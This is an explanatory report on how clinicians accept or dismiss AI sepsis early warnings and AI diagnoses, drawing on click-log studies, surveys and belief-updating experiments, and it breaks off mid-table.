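# Do clinicians accept AI early warnings more readily than AI diagnoses, and does acceptance decide the benefit?

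## What are early warnings and model diagnoses, and what counts as accepting one?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians (doctors, nurses and others who treat patients) information or advice about a particular patient during care. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as showing a reminder whenever a blood pressure reading passes a limit. Newer ones use artificial intelligence. Some use a statistical model trained on past patients' records to calculate a probability from a new patient's measurements. Others use a large language model to comment on the clinician's notes. Some of these systems warn that a patient is at risk before anyone has made a diagnosis. Others name a disease, or contradict a diagnosis the clinician has already made.

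It seems plausible that clinicians accept AI early warnings more readily than AI diagnoses, since a warning leaves the diagnosis to them. A second hypothesis is that patients benefit more from systems whose advice clinicians accept more often. Both depend on how we define "warning", "diagnosis" and "acceptance", terms that researchers use loosely.

### One night on a surgical ward

Mrs Novak, an invented patient, is 71 and had a bowel operation two days ago. Her hospital runs software that recalculates every inpatient's risk of sepsis whenever new measurements arrive. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. At 10 p.m. her estimated risk is 3%. By 1 a.m. her pulse has risen to 110, she is breathing faster, and the estimate is 14%. The hospital set its threshold at 10%, so a flag appears beside her name on the ward's patient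 list.

A nurse opens the flag at twenty past one and phones the doctor on call. The doctor examines Mrs Novak, suspects dehydration, and clicks "not sepsis", but sends off blood tests anyway. The results come back at half past three and show that her kidneys are failing. The software then displays a second message, that the findings fit sepsis and dehydration is unlikely to explain them. The doctor returns to the bedside, agrees, and enters sepsis in the record. The software offers a ready-made order for a penicillin. Mrs Novak is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor closes the order and prescribes a different antibiotic by hand at ten past four.

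The one o'clock flag is an early warning, a model output that identifies a patient as being at raised risk of a condition, or of getting worse, before a clinician has made the diagnosis. The message at half past three is a model diagnosis, which names the condition the patient has now or marks the clinician's diagnosis as wrong. This message does both. The penicillin order is a treatment recommendation, which proposes an action and need not name a disease. All three are alerts because they reached the ward without anyone asking for them.

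A warning is a weaker claim than a diagnosis. If the 14% estimate is accurate, about six in seven patients with that score will not develop sepsis, so a doctor who clicks "not sepsis" will usually be right. If the software instead states that Mrs Novak has sepsis, a doctor who clicks "not sepsis" is contradicting it.

### Where the line blurs

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for prediction research, separates diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur in the future. In this report, a model's output counts as an early warning only if no clinician has made the diagnosis yet. The same output can therefore be an early warning for one patient but not for another who has already been diagnosed.

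Sepsis alerts can be hard to classify as warnings or diagnoses. Organ damage is part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert that fires once organs are failing is close to a diagnosis, whatever its developers call it. One well-studied system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) developed at Johns Hopkins, held back its alerts until some sign of organ dysfunction had appeared, because clinicians asked for this (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). If clinicians accept such an alert, that is rather weak evidence that they would accept a warning issued before there is anything to see at the bedside.

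When a tool checks a clinician's work, its alert can also be a model diagnosis. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied one such tool in Kenya, AI Consult, which runs a language model in the background of each visit and interrupts when the clinician's diagnosis or plan looks unsafe.

Regulators have not found a clear boundary between warnings and diagnoses either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which decision support software counts as a medical device partly by whether it offers options to weigh or gives a specific output or directive. Under the FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sepsis and stroke alarms fall in the second group, as does software that detects a patient's deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Urgency also matters. The agency does not intend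 to enforce its device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from ordinary record data, but it does intend to oversee the same software if the estimate covers the next 24 hours.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, but the 2026 version drops that statement, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out. The FDA's *Product Classification* database has a single device class for software that aids "in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis". Users may well distinguish prediction from diagnosis, however. After the 2022 guidance came out, an interviewee told the trade publication MedTech Dive that there is "a distinction in people's minds around prediction and diagnosis", and gave sepsis as the example. Whether clinicians see an output as a prediction or a diagnosis probably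 affects acceptance more than how a regulator classifies it.

The research literature has the same overlap. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, sorted 275 publications by type of application and counted 142 as diagnostic and 192 as predictive, so at least 59 were both.

### How often an alert is right

Four numbers describe how a model performs, and the last affects clinicians most directly. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have or will develop the condition. Sensitivity is the share of those 200 whom the model flags. At 80% sensitivity, the model flags 160 and misses 40. Specificity is the share of the other 9,800 whom the model does not flag. At 95% specificity, 9,310 are not flagged and 490 are flagged by mistake.

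| | Have or develop the condition | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| No alert | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to have, the condition. Here it is 160 out of 650, or about 25%. The other three-quarters of alerts are false, even though sensitivity and specificity both seem good. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts.

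The fourth number is how common the condition is among the patients screened. Suppose the same model is run only on 1,000 patients whom doctors already suspect of having the condition, and 400 of them have it. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model produces 320 true alerts and 30 false ones, and the positive predictive value rises to 91%. A warning from a model that screens everybody before doctors suspect anything will therefore tend to be wrong more often than a diagnosis offered late in the work-up, even if the two models are equally good. Clinicians who accept fewer of the warnings may simply be responding to that difference.

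Late alerts can be redundant, meaning that they correctly flag something the clinician already suspects or is treating. If the half-past-three message had reached Mrs Novak's doctor at five, it would have been accurate but useless. Redundant alerts can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product that reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture, the standard test for bacteria in the blood. On this account, much of the model's apparent foresight came from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

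### Seen, evaluated, confirmed, acted on

Clinicians must see an alert before they can accept it, and acceptance then has three levels. They evaluate an output when they record a judgement on it, favourable or not. They confirm it when they agree with it, and they act on it when they change the patient's care because of it. They override an alert when they dismiss it or decide against its advice.

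The levels do not always follow in order. Mrs Novak's doctor saw the one o'clock flag, evaluated it and declined to confirm it, but still acted on it by ordering the blood tests that led to the diagnosis. The penicillin order was logged as an override, yet the patient received an antibiotic minutes later.

Real systems can score high on one level and low on the next. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians at the hospitals using TREWS evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. One could therefore accurately report an acceptance rate of 89% or about 34%. A system's design can also fix a level in advance. Korom and colleagues describe red AI Consult messages that clinicians must view and acknowledge before they can continue. This guarantees that clinicians see the message, but not that they heed it.

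*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked every click on a rule-based, non-AI alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, with orders already ticked, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. It fired 1,243 times over a year. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it another 14.6%. Even those who accepted it often left the orders unsigned. They placed the suggested blood test after 28.2% of alerts but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so a signed test followed roughly 9% of all alerts. No doctor signed the suggested electronic consultation with a kidney specialist.

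The alert failed if judged by the click log alone, but the reasons doctors gave for overriding it were often postponements more than disagreements. The most common reason, chosen after 22.7% of all alerts, was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement. Others planned to review the chart or talk to the patient first, and a few typed comments such as "already discussed" and "done". Some did disagree with the alert, because the patient had reacted badly to the drug before or did not have kidney disease.

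The study was part of a randomised trial, which shows how much the click log missed. In the comparison group, the alert fired silently and doctors never saw it. Doctors placed orders in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients in the alert group and 34.6% in the comparison group. So the alert did change care, mostly through orders that doctors wrote outside it. About a third of patients in the comparison group got the recommended care even though their doctors saw no alert. A study without a control group would have credited the software with care that doctors would have given anyway, which is why the definition of acting on an alert needs the words "because of it".

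Other studies define acceptance differently. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) counts a response only if the clinician took a substantive action, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, and not if they only acknowledged the alert. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025), the plan for a test of opioid overdose alerts, separately counts the alerts that appeared, the alerts that led to an accepted order for naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), and the orders that doctors selected but left unsigned. Readers can't compare acceptance rates from studies like these without knowing which level each one measured. Many studies measure none of these levels. Xu and colleagues found workflow or process measures in only 13 of the 275 publications they reviewed.

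A clinician can act on an alert without helping the patient. A process outcome is a change in care, such as giving an antibiotic at ten past four instead of at the morning round. A patient outcome is a change in health, such as fewer deaths. Mrs Novak's earlier antibiotics are a process outcome even if she would have recovered just as well with later treatment.

### Why more acceptance is not always better

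Of the 650 alerts in the table, 160 are correct. A clinician with perfect judgement would confirm only those, for an acceptance rate of 25%. Confirming all 650 would raise the rate to 100% but include 490 errors. When acceptance means confirming the alert, the best possible rate is therefore the positive predictive value, and any higher rate guarantees some errors.

Reaching that rate doesn't prove good judgement either. Two wards could have the same acceptance rate, each confirming 160 of the 650 alerts. Clinicians on one ward might confirm 140 true alerts and 20 false ones, while those on the other click more or less at random and confirm about 39 true and 121 false. The wards differ in selective acceptance, which means accepting correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Measuring it requires finding out afterwards which alerts were right.

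Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts, caused by the alerts' number, repetition or low accuracy. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, say the concept is poorly defined and propose two mechanisms. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which they have seen the same alert too many times.

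Automation bias is over-reliance on a system's suggestions. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. In the table, clinicians could make errors of commission on the 490 false alerts and errors of omission on the 40 sick patients without an alert. The acceptance rate excludes those 40 patients because there was no alert to accept.

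A hospital can also raise acceptance without improving the model's output. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists reviewing AI assessments of depression and trauma, and adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. One rule in the simulation turned weakly favoured overrides into confirmations, so the figure illustrates the possibility but doesn't measure how real psychologists behave. Real doctors do sometimes accept by accident. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed the blood pressure alert's drug order by mistake. One came to light when a patient read a visit summary and noticed a drug they had never taken.

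## How do clinicians respond to early warnings?

One of the most detailed records of how clinicians respond to an AI early warning comes from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system. Its developers analysed alerts at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C. area, starting in April 2018 at the first hospital and ending in March 2020. The figures are old by the standards of AI, but few later studies have counted responses as carefully. Johns Hopkins University and two of the researchers have a financial interest in the system, because they are entitled to revenue from the company that licenses it. One of those two researchers also founded the company.

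### Nine in ten evaluated, four in ten confirmed

TREWS displayed an icon beside the patient's name and did not interrupt anyone. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who clicked it could see which findings had triggered the alert, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and the state of the patient's sepsis treatment. The clinician could then record whether the patient had sepsis, or leave the question unanswered.

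The system screened 469,419 hospital visits and raised an alert in 31,591 of them (6.7%). The 89% that clinicians evaluated, usually within three hours, came to 28,243 alerts, and the 38% of those that they confirmed came to 10,644. The researchers later searched the records for patients who had met the criteria for sepsis. For those patients, clinicians evaluated 95% of the alerts and confirmed 71% of the ones they evaluated. Subtraction gives the rest:

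| | Sepsis established later | No sepsis established | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| Not evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| All alerts | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

An evaluation rate of 89% was unusually high, as the developers put response rates for earlier decision support systems at between 6% and 45%. TREWS may have done better because it was more accurate and less intrusive, but the hospitals also worked hard to get clinicians to use it. Educators met clinicians before each launch and recruited local champions, and the technical and clinical teams followed each unit's use of the alerts through weekly emails. At one of the hospitals, TREWS also had a weak predecessor, a rule-based sepsis pop-up that Henry and colleagues describe.

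The 38% confirmation rate for TREWS is harder to interpret, because clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. A clinician who thought the patient didn't have sepsis yet but needed watching had to either confirm sepsis anyway or dismiss the alert. So although TREWS was an early warning system, its confirmation rate measures agreement with a diagnosis. Clinicians probably agreed more often that the patient was at raised risk, but nobody recorded this.

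### Confirmed alerts on patients without sepsis

Clinicians confirmed 5,256 (about 25%) of the 20,640 evaluated alerts on patients without retrospective sepsis. Retrospective sepsis was identified by a later search of the records. The clinicians' responses were still far from random, since about 51% of the patients whose alerts they confirmed had retrospective sepsis, compared with 13% of those whose alerts they dismissed.

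Some of the 25% may be automation bias. But doctors also suspect sepsis wrongly without any software, and the study had no comparison group whose alerts stayed hidden, so it can't show how many of these judgements the alert caused. It also can't show how many patients received antibiotics they didn't need, because the researchers had no measure of over-prescription.

Some of the 5,256 confirmations may not have been mistakes. The retrospective criteria required signs of suspected infection and acute organ dysfunction within 48 hours of each other, with an adjustment for other illnesses that could explain the same readings. A patient with a serious infection but healthy organs would not qualify, nor would one whose doctor treated the infection before any organ failed. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) examined such cases for a newer sepsis model in San Diego, in *Development and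 prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. Two of the researchers, both clinicians, reviewed the charts of 50 patients whom the model had flagged but who did not meet the sepsis criteria. They agreed that 31 of the 50 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. The paper's abstract overstates this by reporting that 62% "had bacterial infections", but even a suspected infection would have given a doctor a reason to confirm the alert.

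The criteria also identify sepsis later than clinicians would treat it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. If clinicians treat that early, some patients may never meet the definition.

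Another flaw in the criteria would make clinicians look more accurate than they were. Orders that signal suspected infection count towards the retrospective definition of sepsis, and a doctor who confirms an alert is likely to place them. A doctor who wrongly dismisses an alert may not, and the patient may then not be counted as a sepsis case. The 71% may therefore overstate how often clinicians recognised sepsis, while the 25% probably overstates how often they wrongly confirmed alerts.

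### Which true alerts clinicians dismissed

Clinicians dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients retrospectively identified as having sepsis. To find out which alerts were dismissed, the researchers narrowed the data to cases in which the alert could have made a difference. They kept 2,463 sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order when the alert fired, whose clinician responded within three hours, and who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, also 29%, so they were no less willing to confirm an alert when treatment had not begun.

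Clinicians were 46% more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient scored above the median on a general measure of acute illness, after adjustment for the other factors in the analysis. This may be because very ill patients often have several problems, any of which could explain a fast pulse or low blood pressure.

Clinicians were also 28% more likely to dismiss the alert when the patient had at most one of three key signs of sepsis: an abnormal temperature, an abnormal white blood cell count, and raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). This finding is less certain than the one on severity because the difference appears only after adjustment, not in the raw figures.

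After adjustment, dismissals were about 20% more common in the evening and at night. The size of this effect is uncertain because the adjusted ratio for the day shift was also above one, and all three shifts can't be above average. The unadjusted figures are easier to interpret: there were 13% fewer dismissals by day and 15% more at night. The researchers suggest that busy clinicians found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to deal with it. However, dismissals were no more common when a unit had just admitted many patients or received many alerts, so workload as they measured it does not explain the pattern.

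Who received the alert mattered at least as much. Emergency department clinicians were less than half as likely to dismiss a true alert as those on the wards, and clinicians who had evaluated another TREWS alert in the past 30 days were a third less likely to do so than those who had not. Clinicians also dismissed alerts 31% less often for patients over 70.

The result on missing signs matters most for early warnings. A warning is most valuable when the patient does not yet look ill, because a doctor who can see a fever and a high lactate hardly needs one. But clinicians also have the least bedside evidence to confirm the warning in those cases. Mrs Novak's flag arrived at one in the morning, before any blood results, and her doctor clicked "not sepsis". TREWS sent alerts only after some organ dysfunction had appeared, so clinicians could find some evidence of illness even in patients without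 key signs. They could well dismiss a higher proportion of alerts from a system that fires hours earlier, but the TREWS data can't show how much higher.

In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), a review of their views, health professionals said they valued predictions when the data were diffuse and the right course was hard to judge. Yet in the TREWS records, clinicians more often dismissed true alerts for patients of roughly this kind. Perhaps clinicians like the idea of help with unclear cases but, with a particular patient, trust the signs they can see.

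### Surveys in Pennsylvania and San Diego

Click logs show whether clinicians agreed with an alert but not whether they learned anything from it, so researchers have to ask them. In the late 2010s, a team at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed staff about a machine-learning system that warned of severe sepsis and septic shock. The system raised 247 alerts over six weeks. The team sent the staff involved one survey within six hours of each alert and another after 48 hours. Nurses returned 132 responses to the first survey, and doctors and other prescribers returned 83.

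Among the prescribers, 67% thought at the time of the alert that the patient had sepsis, but only 6% said the alert had changed their management. Most of the gap seems to arise because prescribers already knew what the alert flagged. Only 10% had found anything new after responding to it, and 64% said it had not altered their view of the patient's risk. Those who found it unhelpful complained that it fired on already known abnormalities or irrelevant findings.

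Nurses viewed the alert more favourably than prescribers did. Of the nurses who responded, 28% said it had changed management and 40% found it helpful at six hours, when only 13% of prescribers found it helpful. The share of prescribers who found it helpful rose to 33% at 48 hours, perhaps because the alert had by then proved right for some patients. But only 30 prescribers answered the second survey, and they may have been the more interested ones.

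A newer case is COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis in two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego. Both a click log and a survey exist for COMPOSER. Nurses see a pop-up when they open the chart of a patient at risk, while doctors see an entry on the department's patient board. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the nurses' responses from December 2022 to April 2023. There were about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% without giving a response, and in about 55% of cases they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". The rates held steady over the five months.

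The log records whether nurses intended to call a doctor, but not whether they did. Patients whose nurses planned to call received antibiotics sooner than those whose nurses suspected no infection. In the paper's worked example, the expected waits from arrival were 7.7 and 14.5 hours. But patients whose nurses replied that sepsis treatment or tests were already in progress received antibiotics almost as quickly as those whose nurses planned to call. This suggests that the response partly reflected how obvious the infection was, so the difference in waiting time is a poor measure of what the calls achieved. The TREWS figures have the same weakness, because clinicians confirm alerts most readily when the illness is obvious. Sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours earlier than the others, and patients with confirmed alerts were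 also less likely to die.

Between May and September 2023, Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues sent a survey to nearly 250 staff who had just cared for a patient with a COMPOSER alert. They received 114 responses, 76 of them from doctors (*Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, 2024). One of the researchers worked for the company Healcisio. Of the respondents, 38% found the alert useful, 39% were neutral and 23% did not find it useful. The researchers combined the first two groups to report that 77% had a "positive or neutral" view, which is a generous summary because most respondents did not call the alert useful.

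Among doctors with up to five years' experience, 14% said the alert had changed their management, compared with none of the more experienced doctors. The 14% is probably fewer than ten people, and the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also conclude that nurses saw more benefit than doctors did, but they found no significant difference between the two groups on usefulness (p = 0.449).

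Nurses said they would pass on more than half of COMPOSER's alerts, but few of the doctors surveyed changed anything in response. If most of the patients were already under investigation, doctors could have accepted the alerts and still had little to change. Ramesh and colleagues argue that a 14% rate of changes in care is meaningful and could help explain a fall in deaths after the system's launch. An alert that corrects the care of one patient in seven could be worth having, provided doctors would otherwise have missed those patients, but the survey did not establish whether they would have.

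Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, report a third survey, of trainee doctors at Penn State's medical centre (not the University of Pennsylvania) in March 2022. The sepsis alert was an older, rule-based kind that popped up whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 22.5% found it helpful. Among the 67 who disliked some part of the system, 75% complained about alerts for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% about alerts for patients already receiving treatment.

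However, only 13.7% of the trainees replied, and annoyed people may be more likely to answer. The alert linked to an "advisor" that suggested tests and drugs. Thirty-three trainees called the advisor helpful, though only nine had ever used it. Surveys like this are better for finding complaints than for measuring acceptance.

### Scores that clinicians leave unmentioned

Some early warnings appear only as a number in the patient's record, which clinicians can ignore without having to dismiss an alert. *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features* (2024) reports a study in which 12 clinicians reviewed simulated sepsis cases in a mock record that included a score for the risk of deterioration. When they first analyzed a case, the clinicians worked from the clinical data and did not mention the score. After an interviewer asked about it, they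 discussed it in later cases, but they were unsure how to interpret it and wanted to know how its developers had derived and tested it. They thought the score would be most useful for deciding whom to see first from a list of many patients.

This result comes from twelve people reading invented cases, with no nurse to point out the score, so it can't establish how often scores go unnoticed on a ward. But it does expose a gap in the click logs, which can't distinguish clinicians who never noticed a score from those who considered it and accepted or rejected it.

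In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors who use an early warning score every day at two hospitals in Brisbane. The system calculates the score from a single set of vital signs, and the larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts a year for 116,000 admissions. Hospital rules require the nurse to examine the patient when the score passes a threshold and to notify a doctor if it is high enough. A response rate from these hospitals would therefore mostly measure whether staff follow the rules.

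The doctors said a nurse's concern influenced them more than the score did. They found the points arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, such as heart or lung failure. Nurses were more interested in advice on what to do at each level. Blythe and colleagues recommend that such systems not suggest possible diagnoses until someone has examined the patient, so that clinicians keep an open mind. This fits the idea that clinicians welcome a bare warning more than a diagnosis at this stage, but it is a design recommendation based on 15 interviews, and no one in Brisbane compared warnings with diagnoses.

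In both San Diego and Brisbane, a nurse often passes the warning to the doctor. The doctor may then be accepting the nurse's judgement as much as the software's warning, and a study that records only one clinician's response will be incomplete.

### Few response rates from newer systems

Research on sepsis prediction has grown quickly, but most of it measures only accuracy. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) covered 11 studies in emergency care, and only three of them examined outcomes in real use. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (2026), a review of models for intensive care, found that few studies had tested a model in real clinical work. Many also did not consistently report false alert rates, which readers need to judge whether an acceptance rate is too low or too high.

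For the newer San Diego system, Shashikumar and colleagues supplemented COMPOSER with a large language model that reads the clinical notes in borderline cases and looks for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. In live use in May and June 2024, the combined system had a positive predictive value of 58%, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone on the same patients, with no loss of sensitivity. The published results cover the model's accuracy but not the nurses' responses, so it is unknown whether clinicians now confirm more of the alerts.

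### From 94% to zero

Available response rates for sepsis warnings range from zero to 94%, mostly because researchers counted different things as a response. Rates are high for acknowledging or evaluating an alert, moderate for agreeing with it or passing it on, and low for changing care. The figures for changed care come from clinicians' own reports, with no comparison group, and may miss changes that clinicians did not notice or attribute to the alert.

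| System and respondents | What the researchers counted | Rate | Level of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER, nurses, 2022–23 | Gave a response before closing the alert | 94% of alerts | Acknowledged; some responses also evaluated it |
| TREWS, doctors and other prescribers, 2018–20 | Recorded whether the patient had sepsis | 89% of alerts | Evaluated |
| COMPOSER, nurses, 2022–23 | Chose to notify a doctor at once | About 55% of alerts | Intended to act |
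| TREWS, doctors and other prescribers, 2018–20 | Agreed that the patient had sepsis | 38% of evaluated alerts, 34% of all alerts | Confirmed |
| University of Pennsylvania, nurses, late 2010s | Said the alert changed management | 28% of respondents | Acted on, by their own account |
| COMPOSER, doctors with up to five years' experience, 2023 | Said the alert changed management | 14% of respondents | Acted on, by their own account |
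| Penn State rule-based alert, trainees, 2022 | Had ever used the linked advisor | 11% of those who knew the alert | Used the tool at least once |
| University of Pennsylvania, doctors and other prescribers, late 2010s | Said the alert changed management | 6% of respondents | Acted on, by their own account |
| COMPOSER, doctors with more experience, 2023 | Said the alert changed management | 0% of respondents | Acted on, by their own account |

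## How do clinicians respond to a diagnosis stated by a model?

When a doctor on a ward dismisses a sepsis alert, the click log doesn't record whether the doctor distrusted the software or had information the software lacked. An experiment can separate these explanations by holding constant what the doctor knows and how accurate the output is. Researchers have run several such experiments with model diagnoses, and the most tightly controlled one varied only where doctors believed a test result had come from.

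### One test result, two labels

For *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians at the end of 2025. The physicians came from more than a fifth of the country's primary care clinics. The invitation described a questionnaire about treating infections and did not mention AI. Each physician read six invented cases of young women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result, randomly positive or negative, and answered both questions again.

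For 193 of the physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a chemically treated strip that Danish physicians routinely use to detect signs of white blood cells in urine. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result to predict whether a laboratory culture would find bacteria. Cultures take two to four days, so doctors usually have to decide on treatment without a culture result. The researchers told each group that its dipstick or AI tool had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, so a physician who cared only about accuracy would have responded to both in the same way.

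A dipstick result moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and an AI result moved them by 7.6 points less, a reduction of 41%. Most of the gap came from physicians who hardly responded to the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% moved their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% of the dipstick group. Physicians who did use the AI gave its positive results about as much weight as others gave a positive dipstick.

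Physicians who ignored the AI tended to mention general scepticism or the tool's lack of transparency when asked what had influenced them. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Physicians who used the AI were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, but Danish doctors rarely face malpractice suits, so this might not hold in the United States. Ignoring the AI was not clearly linked to a physician's age, familiarity with generative AI or quality of prescribing. It was more common in clinics that relied heavily on phone consultations and less common in those that made more use of email and microscopes.

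Some of the physicians' caution may have been reasonable. The AI tool drew on past diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which were already in the case descriptions, so physicians could have seen its result as partly old information. A dipstick, by contrast, measures something that no case description contains. But the overlap between the tool's data and the case descriptions was small, and can't easily explain why so many physicians barely changed their judgments.

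### Why negative results counted for less

Bayesian updating is the mathematically correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 50% chance of infection, or odds of 1 to 1. With the accuracy given in the experiment, a positive result appears in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones. It is twice as common in infected patients, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A negative result appears in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected ones, so it divides the odds by three, to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The negative result is stronger evidence, so it should change the physician's estimate more.

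Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight the physicians gave each kind of result, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. For the dipstick, the weights were 1.07 for a positive result and 1.12 for a negative one. For the AI they were 0.87 and 0.55. Applied to a patient with an initial probability of 50%, those weights give the following estimates:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
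|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with an AI result | 65% | 35% |

The AI figures are averages that include physicians who ignored the tool. But even among those who used it, a negative AI result would lower the estimate only to about 30%. The researchers' explanation is that doctors learn in training that a dipstick without white blood cells helps to rule out infection. They have no such rule for a new AI tool, and apparently could not work one out just from seeing its sensitivity and specificity.

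This affected prescribing. In 210 cases, the physician had planned to prescribe antibiotics and then received a negative result. Physicians changed the plan about 40% of the time when that result came from a dipstick, but only about 25% of the time when it came from the AI. Across all cases with a negative result, they prescribed antibiotics in about 18% with the AI and 14% with the dipstick, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). There was no significant difference after positive results. Here, distrust of the AI led physicians to give more antibiotics because they discounted its negative results.

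The same physicians could also give an AI result too much influence by counting the same evidence twice. In three further cases, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told about half of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing, and told the others that the two results were independent. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, although the first group should have changed theirs by about 7 points less. In a small set of comparable cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result also raised prescribing from 8% to 16%.

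### Radiologists and chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reports an earlier experiment that found a similar combination of errors. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the probabilities given by a 2019 AI model. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, so most of the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

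Seeing the AI's output reduced the distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. On average, the AI's output did not improve their accuracy, but access to the patient's clinical history did. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. They also treated the two as independent, even though both came from the same X-ray.

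Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate, whereas underweighting good advice should only reduce its benefit. Suppose a radiologist is unsure about a faint shadow, and the AI gives a 40% probability of disease based on the same shadow. The radiologist double counts the shadow by treating the AI's prediction as a second reason for concern. The AI's help improved accuracy when it confidently predicted that a disease was absent, but reduced accuracy when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, hospitals should give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

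*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on belief updating, presented AI advice as a recommendation instead of a probability. Its participants also held on to their first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. They gave the AI more weight if they believed it was accurate.

### Four in five disagreements settled in the model's favour

A model influenced clinicians much more in a study of ear disease in Seoul. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 images of eardrums to three professors of otology (ear medicine) and ten residents (doctors in specialist training). For each image, the clinicians chose one of two main diseases (a perforated eardrum with chronic infection, or fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images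 again, this time with the model's answer in front of them. The model named a condition, with no probability or explanation, and was right for 95 of the 100 images.

In 499 of the resulting 1,300 pairs of diagnoses, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the model's. In 395 of those 499 (79.2%), the clinician's second diagnosis matched the model's.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
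|---|---|---|---|
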